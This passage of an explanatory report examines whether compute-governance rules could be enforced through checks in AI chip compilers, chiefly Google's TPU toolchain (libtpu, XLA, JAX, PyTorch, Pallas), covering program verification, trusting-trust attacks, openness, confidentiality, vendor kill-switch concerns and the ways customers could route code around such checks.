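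These ratings are Ansari's own judgments, based on published literature rather than a survey of engineers. Where sources disagree, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings may not reflect secret work by chipmakers or governments. None of the 20 mechanisms is a compiler check. The nearest are classifying workloads and attesting to what they do, and Ansari rates neither as ready for use against someone who is actively trying to cheat.

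Ansari also argues that a mechanism doesn't have to be unbreakable. It can deter a company by making cheating cost more than obeying the rule. A state with a specialist laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one is implausible. The more serious danger is that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

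Some proposals don't require understanding the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid license. In one version that Ansari cites, a GPU with an expired license would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. A license controls who can use a chip and for how long. To permit inference but forbid training, the system would still need a way to tell the two apart.

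### Checking a program without trusting its compiler

Computer scientists have long known how to run code safely without trusting the compiler that produced it. A small checker where the code arrives examines each program before it runs.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed one approach, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The computer that will run the program publishes a safety policy. Whoever supplies the program attaches a mathematical proof that it follows the policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof. This check is mechanical, even though the proof may be hard to find, and it does not depend on trusting the supplier or the compiler. If someone alters the program, the proof will normally fail, and if it still holds, the altered program also follows the policy.

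Necula and Lee tested this in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that select network messages for the operating system. Their policy let a filter read only the message and its own working memory, and write only to that memory. It also ruled out endless loops. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, after which the filter could run at full speed.

Native Client, which Google introduced for its Chrome browser, checked programs without requiring a separate proof. Bennet Yee and colleagues explained in 2009 that websites could supply machine code for ordinary PC processors if it followed certain rules. For example, no instruction could cross a 32-byte boundary, and calculated jumps could land only on such boundaries. These rules let a validator find every instruction the program could execute and then establish that the program would stay within its assigned memory and make no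 direct calls to the operating system. The validator's core had fewer than 600 statements of C. Google supplied a suitable compiler, but developers could use any compiler whose output passed the validator.

A third example is the eBPF verifier in Linux. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or measure performance. The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks which values each register might hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is valid and that the program will finish. But in 2020 and 2021, researchers found that attackers could take control of the kernel by exploiting errors in how the verifier tracked ranges of numbers.

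Native Client and eBPF show that a vendor can control what runs on a machine without controlling the compiler. An AI chip with a validator could accept code from any compiler if the code passed the validator's checks. The validator would have to decode the chip's instructions, so whoever wrote the validator would need to know the instruction set.

However, these checkers prove a much simpler property than "not a prohibited training run". Memory safety has a precise definition, and a checker can test it one instruction at a time. If the checker can't prove that an access stays within the permitted range, it can reject the program, and the programmer can usually fix the problem by adding a test before the access.

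Whether a training run is prohibited depends on facts that aren't in the program, such as how long the run lasts, how many chips and what data it uses, and whether the developer has a license. No instruction is unique to training either, since inference and many scientific simulations also consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

A user could also hide the training by controlling it from another computer. If a program only multiplies the matrices it receives, the other computer could train a model by sending it the right matrices in the right order. Any proof about the program's memory use would still be true, but it would contain no information about the training.

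Program checkers also face a theoretical limit, because Rice's theorem implies that none can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The eBPF verifier handles this by rejecting programs it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says it is unclear how much the theorem matters for AI workloads, and notes that a record of the operations a chip performed would avoid the problem.

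Some narrower properties look provable. XLA requires fixed array sizes, so a checker could often calculate the maximum number of operations for a program without open-ended loops. If the checker proves that an executable performs at most 10^18 operations per run, and the loader permits at most a million runs, that executable could perform at most 10^24 operations on the chip. This would not show what the operations were for, but a rule based on total computation might not require that information. The limits would also have to cover other executables and other chips.

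Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended proof-carrying code to AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets certain requirements. They expect AI to write the proofs, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI because a simple checker would verify its work. Such a chip would not need an approved compiler, but someone would first have to express the requirements mathematically. That is possible for "performs no more than 10^18 operations", but nobody has a comparable definition of a dangerous model.

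### New hardware or a software update

An obvious objection to these proposals is that they need hardware or physical access that inspectors don't have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to build flexHEG features into all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start work, whereas a compiler's vendor could add a check in its next release.

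Attaching equipment to existing chips would be faster. For instance, a modified network card could serve as an interlock for traffic between servers. Cankaya wants a system that technicians could install within weeks or months using existing technology, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But unlike a compiler update, this would require someone to enter the data center, fit the taps and guard them.

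Being able to release an update quickly is less of an advantage if users can decline it. Firmware is a compromise, because manufacturers can change it on chips already in use and, if the chip has a suitable processor, might be able to add the signature check that a compiler's refusals depend on. Firmware is still vulnerable to someone with physical access, who may be able to make the chip accept a forged file by disturbing its voltage as it checks the signature.

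The choice also depends on who might be cheating. If the suspect is a customer renting a TPU, Google could run the signature check on a machine the customer can't alter. But if inspectors suspect Google itself, or a government working with its own companies, the suspect writes the compiler and issues its updates. The inspectors would then need evidence from equipment they had supplied or examined themselves, even if it took years to install.

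## The case for open toolchains and against a vendor gatekeeper

Google's customers have reasons to object to a compiler that only Google can read, and most of these reasons are unrelated to treaties. Many engineers want an open toolchain, in which anyone can read and change the programs that turn a model into code for the chip. A compiler check would depend on the kind of vendor control they want to reduce.

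### Faults that users can't see

In *TPUv7*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) make the commercial argument for openness. They complain that Google's TPU compiler, runtime and networking libraries are closed and poorly documented, as is MegaScale, the code that lets one training job span several large groups of TPUs. As a result, both beginners and experts struggle to find out why their programs fail. Patel and colleagues predict that if Google opened the code, it would gain more from new users than it would lose by revealing secrets, as happened with PyTorch and Linux. They don't estimate the size of the gain or the loss.

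*A Developer's Guide to Debugging JAX on Cloud TPUs* (Tan, Kang and Narasimham, 2026) describes tools for reading logs, hardware measurements and performance profiles, and Google's profiler can now display the chip's instruction bundles. Users can see more of what the compiler produced, but they still can't read the compiler's source code or fix faults in it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such fault. Claude models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token when running on TPUs, and they added a workaround. They later found that the model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the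 program could rank different tokens first. XLA was working as designed, because a setting that permits this conversion is on by default.

In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second problem, a bug in the compiler itself. Approximate top-k, a fast way to find the largest values in a list, returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. According to InfoQ (2025), it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

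Anthropic wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on a TPU but gave the right answer on a CPU, and sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the operation. The company then switched to an exact version of top-k, which was slightly less efficient.

The case shows that a compiler fault can damage a product used by millions of people, and that the customer may need the vendor to fix it. It is weaker evidence for opening the source code, because Anthropic blamed the slow diagnosis on things other than the closed compiler: overly noisy tests, privacy rules that kept engineers from reading users' conversations, and two unrelated faults that overlapped with this one.

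Users of an open compiler can fix its bugs without waiting for the vendor. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) used AI agents to generate random programs and look for any whose behavior changed when compiled. Within about ten days, the agents had found some 80 programs that Nvidia's closed compiler, ptxas, translated wrongly, although several may share a cause. They found errors in AMD's open-source compiler at about the same rate. AMD soon fixed five of them, and Lebar could apply those fixes immediately or write new ones. Users of ptxas have to wait for Nvidia's next release.

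A compiler check could slow such repairs. Anthropic dealt with the top-k bug partly by rolling two of its models back to earlier code, on September 4 and September 12. A provider might want approvals to expire, in which case the earlier version may no longer have a valid one when the customer needs it. Every attempted fix would also need a new approval, since it would be a new executable.

A compiler can be open and still include a check, however. A vendor could publish the compiler's source code while the loader accepted only executables from the official, signed build. Similarly, anyone can read and change the Linux kernel, but a computer with secure boot turned on starts only a kernel with an approved signature. TPU customers could then read the compiler's source to find out why their program had failed or why it had been refused.

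They still couldn't run a repaired compiler's output until the vendor signed the repair. The video recorder maker TiVo caused a dispute over a similar restriction in the 2000s. It published its version of Linux but built recorders that wouldn't run modified copies, and the Free Software Foundation rewrote its main software license partly to stop the practice. XLA's license has no such rule. A provider could reduce the problem by allowing unsigned code on a few chips, enough to test a repair but too few for a large training run.

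Publishing the source would also remove whatever protection secrecy now gives and leave enforcement entirely to the loader. A hostile user could privately test different disguises for a forbidden workload against the published check until one passed. Google and Amazon have already published parts of their compiler software, so each would be deciding how much more to release.

### Showing a model's design to a competitor

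The graph that a compiler would inspect contains much of what an AI company keeps secret. It shows the number and size of the layers, the type of attention, the number formats and, in a training step, the method for adjusting the weights. Suppose a graph has a 128 by 8,192 by 2,048 weight array and a step that sends each token to a few of the 128 slices. A competitor would recognize a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and would know the number and size of its experts. Without the values of the weights, the competitor couldn't copy the finished model, but it could copy design choices the developer reached through many expensive experiments.

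Google and Amazon both rent chips to companies they compete with. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, while Google sells its own Gemini models and Amazon its Nova models. Patel and colleagues estimate that a deal for a million TPUs has Anthropic renting 600,000 from Google's cloud and buying the other 400,000 for its own facilities. If Google ran the compiler as a service, Anthropic would have to send its designs to a rival even for the chips it owned. (Google is also an investor in Anthropic, which gives it some reason to keep Anthropic's trust.)

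Customers already share some of this information when a job fails. OpenXLA's *Debugging Workflow* tells users that they may need to upload a dump of their HLO graph for Google's engineers, and MaxText's *Troubleshooting* asks them to give Google the logs when a large job hangs. Even a log can reveal what a customer is running. One of OpenXLA's sample error reports names `jit_loss_and_grad` and `jit_optimizer_apply`, which are clearly the two halves of a training step. But the customer can decide what to send, whereas a mandatory check would examine the whole graph every time. Anthropic's short test program, for example, let the XLA engineers see the top-k bug without seeing all of Claude.

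Bernabei and colleagues recommend that on-chip monitoring report only a few agreed facts, and the same limit could apply to a compiler. It might report only whether the program trains a model and whether that model has more than 100 billion parameters. This would protect most of the customer's design, provided the customer could be sure that nothing else was disclosed.

A customer can't read a closed compiler's code to check whether it hides confidential information in its output, but could run it on an isolated machine and release only a short record in a fixed format. A record with two yes-or-no answers has almost no room for hidden information, while a long log has plenty. A digital signature also has room, because it is a long number that looks random to anyone without the key, so the customer might want to sign the record with separate, open software.

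Even the agreed facts could be valuable to a competitor. A cloud provider already knows from its billing records that a customer is using 20,000 chips. If it also learned that the job was training a model with more than 100 billion parameters, it could guess that a new product was coming. The compiler could instead send the details to a regulator and show the provider only whether the job had a valid license.

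Disputes would be harder to keep confidential. If a customer thinks the compiler has misclassified a weather model as a language model, someone needs to look at the graph, because a yes-or-no record isn't enough to settle the matter. An independent reviewer could do this under a duty of secrecy, but the customer would then have to trust another party.

### Backdoors, kill switches and foreign customers

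A vendor that can refuse dangerous workloads can also refuse legitimate ones. It could hold up a competitor's job, or its government could order it to cut off users in another country if relations worsened. Nvidia has objected to built-in controls for similar reasons, though it was talking about hardware.

Its statement followed a dispute in China over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the United States let H20 sales resume, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. Two members of Congress had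 introduced such a bill, the Chip Security Act, in May. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting material. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, meaning hidden ways to access or control them.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial days later, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. Reber's main example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting officials decrypt them. Researchers found serious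 flaws in it, including one Matt Blaze published in 1994 that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

In the same statement, Reber approves of optional software that the user controls, such as diagnostic tools. A mandatory compiler check would also be software, but users couldn't decline it, so most of his argument would still apply. The check would be less powerful than a kill switch, because refusing to compile a new program doesn't stop one that is already running. Expiring approvals would narrow the difference. If a customer had to renew permission every 30 days, the vendor could end a three-month training run by withholding the next renewal.

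Nvidia has since made one of its optional tools compulsory for some customers. On November 30, 2026, days before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress, the company said that all neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stated aim is to combat smuggling. Locating a chip reveals much less than reading the programs it runs, and it does not disable anything. Still, Nvidia announced this requirement less than 16 months after Reber defended optional software.

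Foreign governments may also doubt what vendors say about their technical abilities. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement the tracking measures. The industry's trade association had publicly called those measures potentially infeasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on the report.

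Publishing the compiler's code would only partly reassure a customer in China or Malaysia. The customer could confirm what the check does today, but the vendor would still hold the signing key and could change the rules in its next release. Under the flexHEG proposals, new rules take effect only after several agreed parties have signed them. That would address the fear of a unilateral change, but the vendor would have to share control of its own compiler.

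### Can anyone verify the compiler?

A more basic difficulty is that the compiler people run may not match its published source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how this could happen in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984.

Thompson first imagined changing a C compiler so that it recognized the source code of Unix's login program and secretly added a second password that always worked. Reading the login program's source code would not reveal the backdoor, but reading the compiler's would, so Thompson added another trick. The C compiler was written in C and compiled its own new versions, so he made it recognize its own source code too and insert both tricks into the result. After compiling this version once, an attacker could delete the tricks from the source code, and the altered compiler would put them back every time it compiled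 the clean source.

An attacker could use this method to add an exception to a compiler check. The published source code might refuse every unlicensed training run, while the compiler in use allows any graph that contains a particular unusual constant.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for such tampering, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires the suspect compiler, its source code and an unrelated second compiler. The tester first compiles the source code with the second compiler. The resulting compiler will differ from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely produce identical instructions, but it should behave as the source code specifies. The tester then uses it to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler and the process has no random elements, the final file should match it bit for bit. Thompson's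 tricks would cause a difference, unless the second compiler contained them too.

Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the large, widely used C compiler GCC and a Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted. The second compiler used in the check can be slow and produce inefficient code, because the tester needs it only once.

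XLA is written in C++, so a tester would apply Wheeler's method to the C++ compiler that builds it. Once that compiler was verified, outsiders with the source code could build XLA's TPU version and compare their file with the one Google had signed. The comparison requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source code gets exactly the same file. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of the build, but Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has done this for most of its packages. Outsiders can't do the test on the TPU compiler while Google keeps its source code closed. Google could let a few inspectors do it privately, but everyone else would have to trust them.

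Inspectors might also recompile a model's graph and compare the files to confirm that a particular executable came from that model, but this would be less reliable. MaxText warns that TPU workers in the same system occasionally compile the same module differently, which can cause errors. OpenXLA treats such a mismatch as a likely bug in JAX or XLA, so Google may be able to eliminate the known causes. Until then, inspectors who got a different file would not know whether the cause was cheating or a compiler fault. They would also need the graph, which brings back the problem of confidentiality.

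A matching build proves only that the signed compiler came from the published code. Someone still has to read the code, and XLA is very large, but AI has made reading such code easier. When Lebar had groups of AI agents read LLVM, which AMD's compiler is built on, they reported a suspected bug in LLVM's AMD code about every four minutes and almost two a minute in its code for ordinary PC processors. Some reports were mistaken and many were minor, but one of the roughly 30 that Lebar had examined could silently corrupt data. The reading cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. Lebar couldn't do the same with ptxas without its source code, but suspected that AI models might soon find bugs by reading the compiled file. If they can, secrecy will give a vendor less protection from both outside scrutiny and people looking for a way around the check.

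### Google's own workloads

The vendor would also have to police itself. Patel and colleagues note that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, so some of the largest training runs that a TPU compiler check would cover are Google's own. Google's engineers have the compiler's source code and can build a version without the check. Google also controls the signing key, the loader and the logs.

Google's Binary Authorization for Borg wouldn't solve this, because it guards against rogue employees, but here management might want to break the rule. A team that is late with a new model might simply ask for an exception, and another team at the same company would decide whether to grant it.

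Google might also write rules that suit its own models better than its customers'. In *What about TVM, XLA, and AI compilers?*, Lattner (2025) recalls that the XLA team never prioritized a design change that helped other chips if it might slow TPUs down. Lattner worked on XLA at Google and now runs Modular, which sells competing software, so his account is informed but may be biased. The history concerns performance, but it also suggests that open code doesn't guarantee shared control, since Lattner says Google still governs OpenXLA, a public project.

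An outside body could hold a second key that would be required to start any large job on any TPU, including Google's own. That body would also need its own evidence of which chips were running, because Google could otherwise leave some out of the system. And Google would have to let the body's software examine its unreleased models, just as it would be asking Anthropic to let a Google compiler examine Claude.

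## Can code reach a Google TPU without Google's compiler?

Google's own engineers could build a TPU compiler that leaves out the check. Customers can't easily do the same, because the usual ways of running code on a TPU all go through libtpu, the closed library that contains Google's compiler back end. But customers can get around the check more simply, by keeping an old version of libtpu or running a program compiled before the check existed. How well Google can prevent this depends on who controls the machine where libtpu runs, and Google has begun selling TPUs to companies that put them in their own data centers.

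### The open and closed parts

Anyone can change XLA's public code and build a working compiler for an Nvidia GPU. In *How to build for TPU ?*, a discussion in XLA's GitHub repository from mid-2024 or earlier, the developer of GoMLX, a machine-learning framework for the Go programming language, asked how to do the same for TPUs. The reply was that the TPU back end isn't open source, so GoMLX would have to use Google's prebuilt library, libtpu.so. A new framework can have its own language and design, but it still has to pass its graphs to that library to run on a TPU.

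The page for Google's *libtpu* library on PyPI, the Python package index, lists three main functions: compiling programs, running them, and handling communication between chips. Version 0.0.52, from November 2026, is about 137 megabytes. Google supplies the library only in compiled form, for Linux computers with ordinary PC processors.

Google opened two related projects in the fall of 2026: TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch models on TPUs, and the XLA Serving Engine, which runs finished models without Python. Both prepare work for XLA, and the back end remains closed. One version of libtpu restored support for Python 3.11 to stay compatible with TorchTPU, according to its release notes. Parts of Mosaic, the compiler for handwritten TPU kernels, are also public in JAX, but libtpu still produces the chip's instructions.

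Publishing these surrounding projects makes a check slightly easier to study but no easier to remove. A developer can now read the code that turns a PyTorch model into StableHLO. After that, the developer can set libtpu to write out its intermediate stages, as Toulme did, but can't rebuild the library without some of those stages.

### JAX and PyTorch

JAX gives libtpu the most complete view of a program because it passes it a whole function, often an entire training step, as one graph.

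PyTorch's route has changed more. Google introduced its first compiled version of PyTorch for TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, in 2020. Developers had to mark the parts of their code that the compiler should handle, and compiling was slow. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), Google began work on a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta, where PyTorch originated, and released it as open source on October 20, 2026. Often developers only need to replace "cuda", which selects an Nvidia GPU, with "tpu" in their code. The team tested this on the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU for training and inference.

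Simpson explains that, despite the new design, developers who program TPUs below the level of Python still use the XLA compiler stack. On GPUs, PyTorch normally compiles models with its own compiler, Inductor, which writes kernels in the Triton language. SemiAnalysis notes that neither is used on TPUs.

Software for serving language models has changed in the same way. vLLM, an open-source program of this kind, previously sent even PyTorch models through JAX to reach XLA. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, had gained versions that use PyTorch directly. These versions no longer need JAX but still need XLA, so a check in the TPU back end would have covered both the old route and the new one.

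PyTorch's eager modes send the back end operations one at a time or in small groups, so a check there would still reveal less than it would with a full graph. Basile and colleagues explain that several machines can share TorchTPU's store of compiled operations and keep it for later sessions. One machine might therefore compile an operation that hundreds of others use, and a log on any of those others would have no record of the compilation.

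Google is also trying to make compiling rarer. Now, a change in the length of a prompt or the number of prompts in a batch can force XLA to compile again. Simpson describes plans for programs that accept a range of sizes. If one program handled every prompt of up to 8,192 tokens, the compiler would receive the maximum length but not the lengths people used. This probably matters little for a large training run, where the sizes rarely change, but it would make a compiler's log a poorer record of how a company uses a finished model.

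### Handwritten kernels

Pallas gives developers much finer control over the chip. A TPU has a large main memory and a smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units, and developers writing a Pallas kernel decide how to cut the arrays into blocks that fit in the smaller one. Suppose the kernel multiplies two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers in blocks of 512 by 512. The result has 256 blocks (16 × 16), and each requires 16 block multiplications, so the kernel's code runs 4,096 times. Pallas can copy in the next blocks while the chip works on the current ones.

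A Pallas kernel still goes through Google's compiler, even though the developer makes decisions that XLA would normally make. JAX attaches the kernel to a custom call as Mosaic intermediate code, and libtpu turns that code into machine instructions when it compiles the rest of the model.

Google's software therefore receives the contents of a custom call, although an analysis of the graph alone would miss them. A compiler can check handwritten kernels only if they arrive in a form it can read, and on TPUs they normally do. Kernels are still harder to interpret than graphs, because a kernel describes how blocks move between memories instead of naming an operation such as "matrix multiplication".

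The check couldn't ignore these kernels, because some of them perform central operations in language models. PyTorch announced an attention kernel for prompts of different lengths, to speed up vLLM on TPUs. SemiAnalysis expects developers to reuse their existing Pallas kernels in TorchTPU instead of rewriting them. TorchTPU also accepts kernels written in Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project.

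A customer could in theory avoid Google's compiler by writing a new one that produces TPU instructions. They would first have to work out the instruction set, which Google doesn't publish, and then find out how libtpu delivers a program to the chip.

### Saved graphs and saved executables

Developers can save a model either as a graph before compiling or as an executable afterward. That choice determines whether a check on the receiving machine has anything to inspect.

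A saved graph still has to go through the compiler. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* explains that the receiving system compiles the file. JAX promises that this will work with versions of its software up to six months newer than the one that saved the file, or up to three weeks older. If a developer saved a graph on December 1, 2026, a JAX release from May 2027 should accept it, and one from mid-November 2026 should too. A release from early 2026 might not. Someone who wanted to avoid a check in newer software might therefore have to save the graph with old software as well. (The promise doesn't cover Pallas kernels, which may stop working sooner.)

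The XLA Serving Engine appears to work the same way. Google's *Supercharging XLA-based inference* (2026) announced it on November 5 as a way to develop a model in Python and then run it from C++. The developer exports the model as an XLA SavedModel, a package containing the StableHLO graph and the model's weights. The serving software loads the package and optimizes it with the XLA compiler. The final compiling almost certainly happens on the machine that serves the model, because StableHLO is a compiler's input and the serving software would have little use for XLA if the package already held TPU instructions. However, one passage in the announcement calls the package "compiled".

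The package is also easy to inspect because it keeps the graph and the weights together. A provider could examine it when the customer uploads it, before any TPU is involved. The amount of logging would be manageable because the compiler doesn't run for each query, and Google says the engine answers more than six million queries a second for services such as Search and YouTube Shorts. The compiler might produce one record for each model on each server, with a few more for different input sizes. But Google built the engine to serve finished models, mostly ones other than large language models, so a check here would miss the large training runs that regulators worry about most.

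A saved executable avoids the compiler on the receiving machine. Developers use saved executables mainly to save time. Google's *Export and serve a trained JAX model*, a tutorial for Nvidia GPUs, recommends compiling in advance to spare the first user a delay, and exporting a graph when the model has to move to another system. If TPU users follow the same practice, most models that pass between companies will be graphs. A hostile user can still choose an executable to avoid the receiving machine's compiler.

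| Route to the TPU | What Google's compiler receives | When it receives it |
|---|---|---|
| JAX | A whole function, often a full training step | At the first call with each set of input sizes |
| PyTorch with a full graph | A large part or all of the model | At the first run, and again if sizes change |
| PyTorch in an eager mode | One operation or a small group | At first use; later uses come from the store |
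| Pallas kernel | The kernel in Mosaic's format, inside a custom call | Together with the surrounding graph |
| Saved graph, including an XLA SavedModel | The whole saved function | When the receiving machine prepares to run it |
| Saved executable | Nothing on the receiving machine | Earlier, possibly on another machine |

### Does anything check where an executable came from?

Google's compiler produced the saved executable, but it may have been a version without the check. To close this gap, the loader or the chip would have to recognize which compiler produced a file and what that compiler had approved.

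The documentation for JAX and MaxText offers some clues about whether the loader now checks where an executable came from. An executable will probably run under a different version of libtpu, so the loader evidently doesn't require a file from its own release, though it could still be checking that the file came from some release. JAX's warning about untrusted executables is less informative, because the danger is mostly in how Python unpacks the file on the host computer, before anything reaches the TPU.

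The way customers compile programs today is better evidence that the loader, whatever tests it makes, probably can't tell an approved program from a forged one. Customers download libtpu from a public site and run it on their own computers, and the files it produces work on TPUs elsewhere. If libtpu signed those files itself, the public download would have to contain the signing key, and a skilled user could find it and sign anything. If libtpu instead requested a signature from a Google server for each program, compiling would fail on a computer without an internet connection.

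To fix this, Google would have to keep the signing key on its own servers, or in hardware that the customer can't open, and compile the program there too, so that nobody could swap in a different graph. Adding a signature to the next release of libtpu wouldn't be enough.

The loader needs similar protection. It is also part of libtpu, so on a rented TPU machine it runs under the customer's control, and the customer could alter it to accept every file.

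### Rented TPUs, license terms and telemetry

Customers who rent TPUs from Google have administrator access to the attached computers, so they can choose which version of libtpu to install. Google's *libtpu* release history lists 71 versions between February 2025 and November 17, 2026, with a new main version about every two weeks in recent months. Google could therefore distribute a check quickly.

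The same history suggests that many customers don't update quickly. In November 2025, Google released a correction to version 0.0.17, which was almost five months and 12 versions old, presumably because someone important was still using it. A company in the middle of a long training run has good reason not to change its compiler, since even a harmless update can alter its results or speed. Google would have to choose between tolerating unchecked versions for months and forcing customers to interrupt their work.

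Google also could not recall old versions of libtpu, because copies on customers' own disks would still work if Google removed those versions from PyPI. DepScope's *libtpu* (2026), an entry in a catalog of software packages, lists about 460,000 downloads a week in May. Many of these are probably automated installations on machines that already had a copy, but the downloads still leave old versions on a great many computers.

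Google has some control through its contracts. DepScope lists libtpu's license as Google Cloud's terms of service, not an open-source license. Google's service-specific terms set conditions for all the software it supplies to cloud customers, and its general terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its services. Google could add a rule that customers must use a recent version of libtpu and leave any check switched on. A company with a large contract would probably obey, because it would lose more by losing access to Google's TPUs than it could gain by cheating. The rule would do little to stop someone who used a false identity or expected to finish before Google noticed.

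The contracts also offer a precedent for mandatory logging. Under terms from Google (2020), certain products called "Premium Software" could send Google the measurements it needed to verify that customers were using them as agreed, and customers were not allowed to interfere. Google has therefore already written the kind of clause that a compiler log would require, although the terms don't show that libtpu sends such data or was ever Premium Software. Customers may also object much more strongly to sending a description of an unreleased model than to the metering that this clause covered.

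### TPUs in other companies' data centers

Until recently, anyone outside Google who wanted to use its large TPUs had to rent them from Google. In July 2026, Google executives told investors that the chips were starting to become a hardware business too (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026), though Google was still keeping most of them for itself. By October, according to Tom's Hardware, TPUs were running in Meta's data centers. That month, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

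Anthropic's purchase shows how fast this business has grown. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 Ironwood-generation TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design them. They valued the chips at about $10 billion, including the racks. A month later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of Ironwood racks and then another $11 billion. If the price per chip stayed the same, the two orders would total roughly 840,000 chips, but the price may have changed.

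More recent figures don't include a chip count for Anthropic. Parekh writes that the company's October 2026 securities filing tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs, but this sum may include both rented and purchased chips. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, around 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The original 400,000 chips would be about half of that quarter's shipments to all buyers, including Google.

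These sales weaken one of the main advantages of checking workloads in Google's compiler, which is that Google also owns the machines and bills customers for using them. When Anthropic or Meta owns the TPUs, Google may not know how long they ran or which computers were attached to them. The owner could also keep the cluster off the internet, and Google would then receive logs only if the owner delivered them.

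Oracle's case differs because it involves three companies. Google writes the compiler, Oracle controls the machines and knows how long each customer used them, and the customer supplies the model. Oracle could run libtpu as a service for its customers and keep the logs itself. A regulator would then need Oracle's cooperation as well as Google's, and the two companies would have to agree on who decides whether a workload is forbidden.

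Google would still have some influence over TPUs it had sold. Their owners depend on new versions of libtpu for bug fixes, faster kernels and support for new models, and the next generation of chips will need a new compiler back end. An owner who refused every update would keep a working cluster, but it would gradually fall behind. But a large buyer could make its purchase conditional on a compiler without a check, or on the right to use a particular version indefinitely. Google wants to win these buyers from Nvidia, so it may well agree.

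### What Google could do now and what it would have to change

Google could start inspecting workloads with a software update. Its compiler's back end already receives full graphs from JAX and much PyTorch code, as well as handwritten kernels in Mosaic's format. A new version of libtpu could estimate a model's size and infer whether the program trains it, at least when the developer isn't trying to hide this. Inspecting programs that use PyTorch's eager modes would take extra work.

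Limited logging is possible now. Libtpu could write its findings to a file on the customer's computer or send them to Google, but a customer with administrator access could delete the file or block the connection. On its own cloud, Google could look for busy chips with no matching log. To do this, Google would need new contract terms and a way to account for programs that customers had compiled earlier. For TPUs in other companies' data centers, it would also need the owner's records of how long the chips ran and a reason to trust those records.

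Google could also make libtpu refuse certain graphs now, which would stop customers who didn't know the rules or didn't care enough to get around them, but not determined ones. To stop determined customers who rent TPUs, Google could move compiling and loading back to computers that customers reach only over a network, where both ran before 2021. Google already owns those computers, so this would probably not require new chips, but customers would lose some speed and control.

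For TPUs that Google has sold, the refusal would have to come from the chip itself or from equipment that the owner can't alter. A firmware update might add a signature check to existing chips, but Google would need a way to stop the owner from restoring the old firmware, and the owner would have to agree to install the update. Google would have the best chance of getting that agreement before the sale, but it may already have sold hundreds of thousands of TPUs without it.

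## Can code reach Amazon's Trainium without Amazon's compiler?

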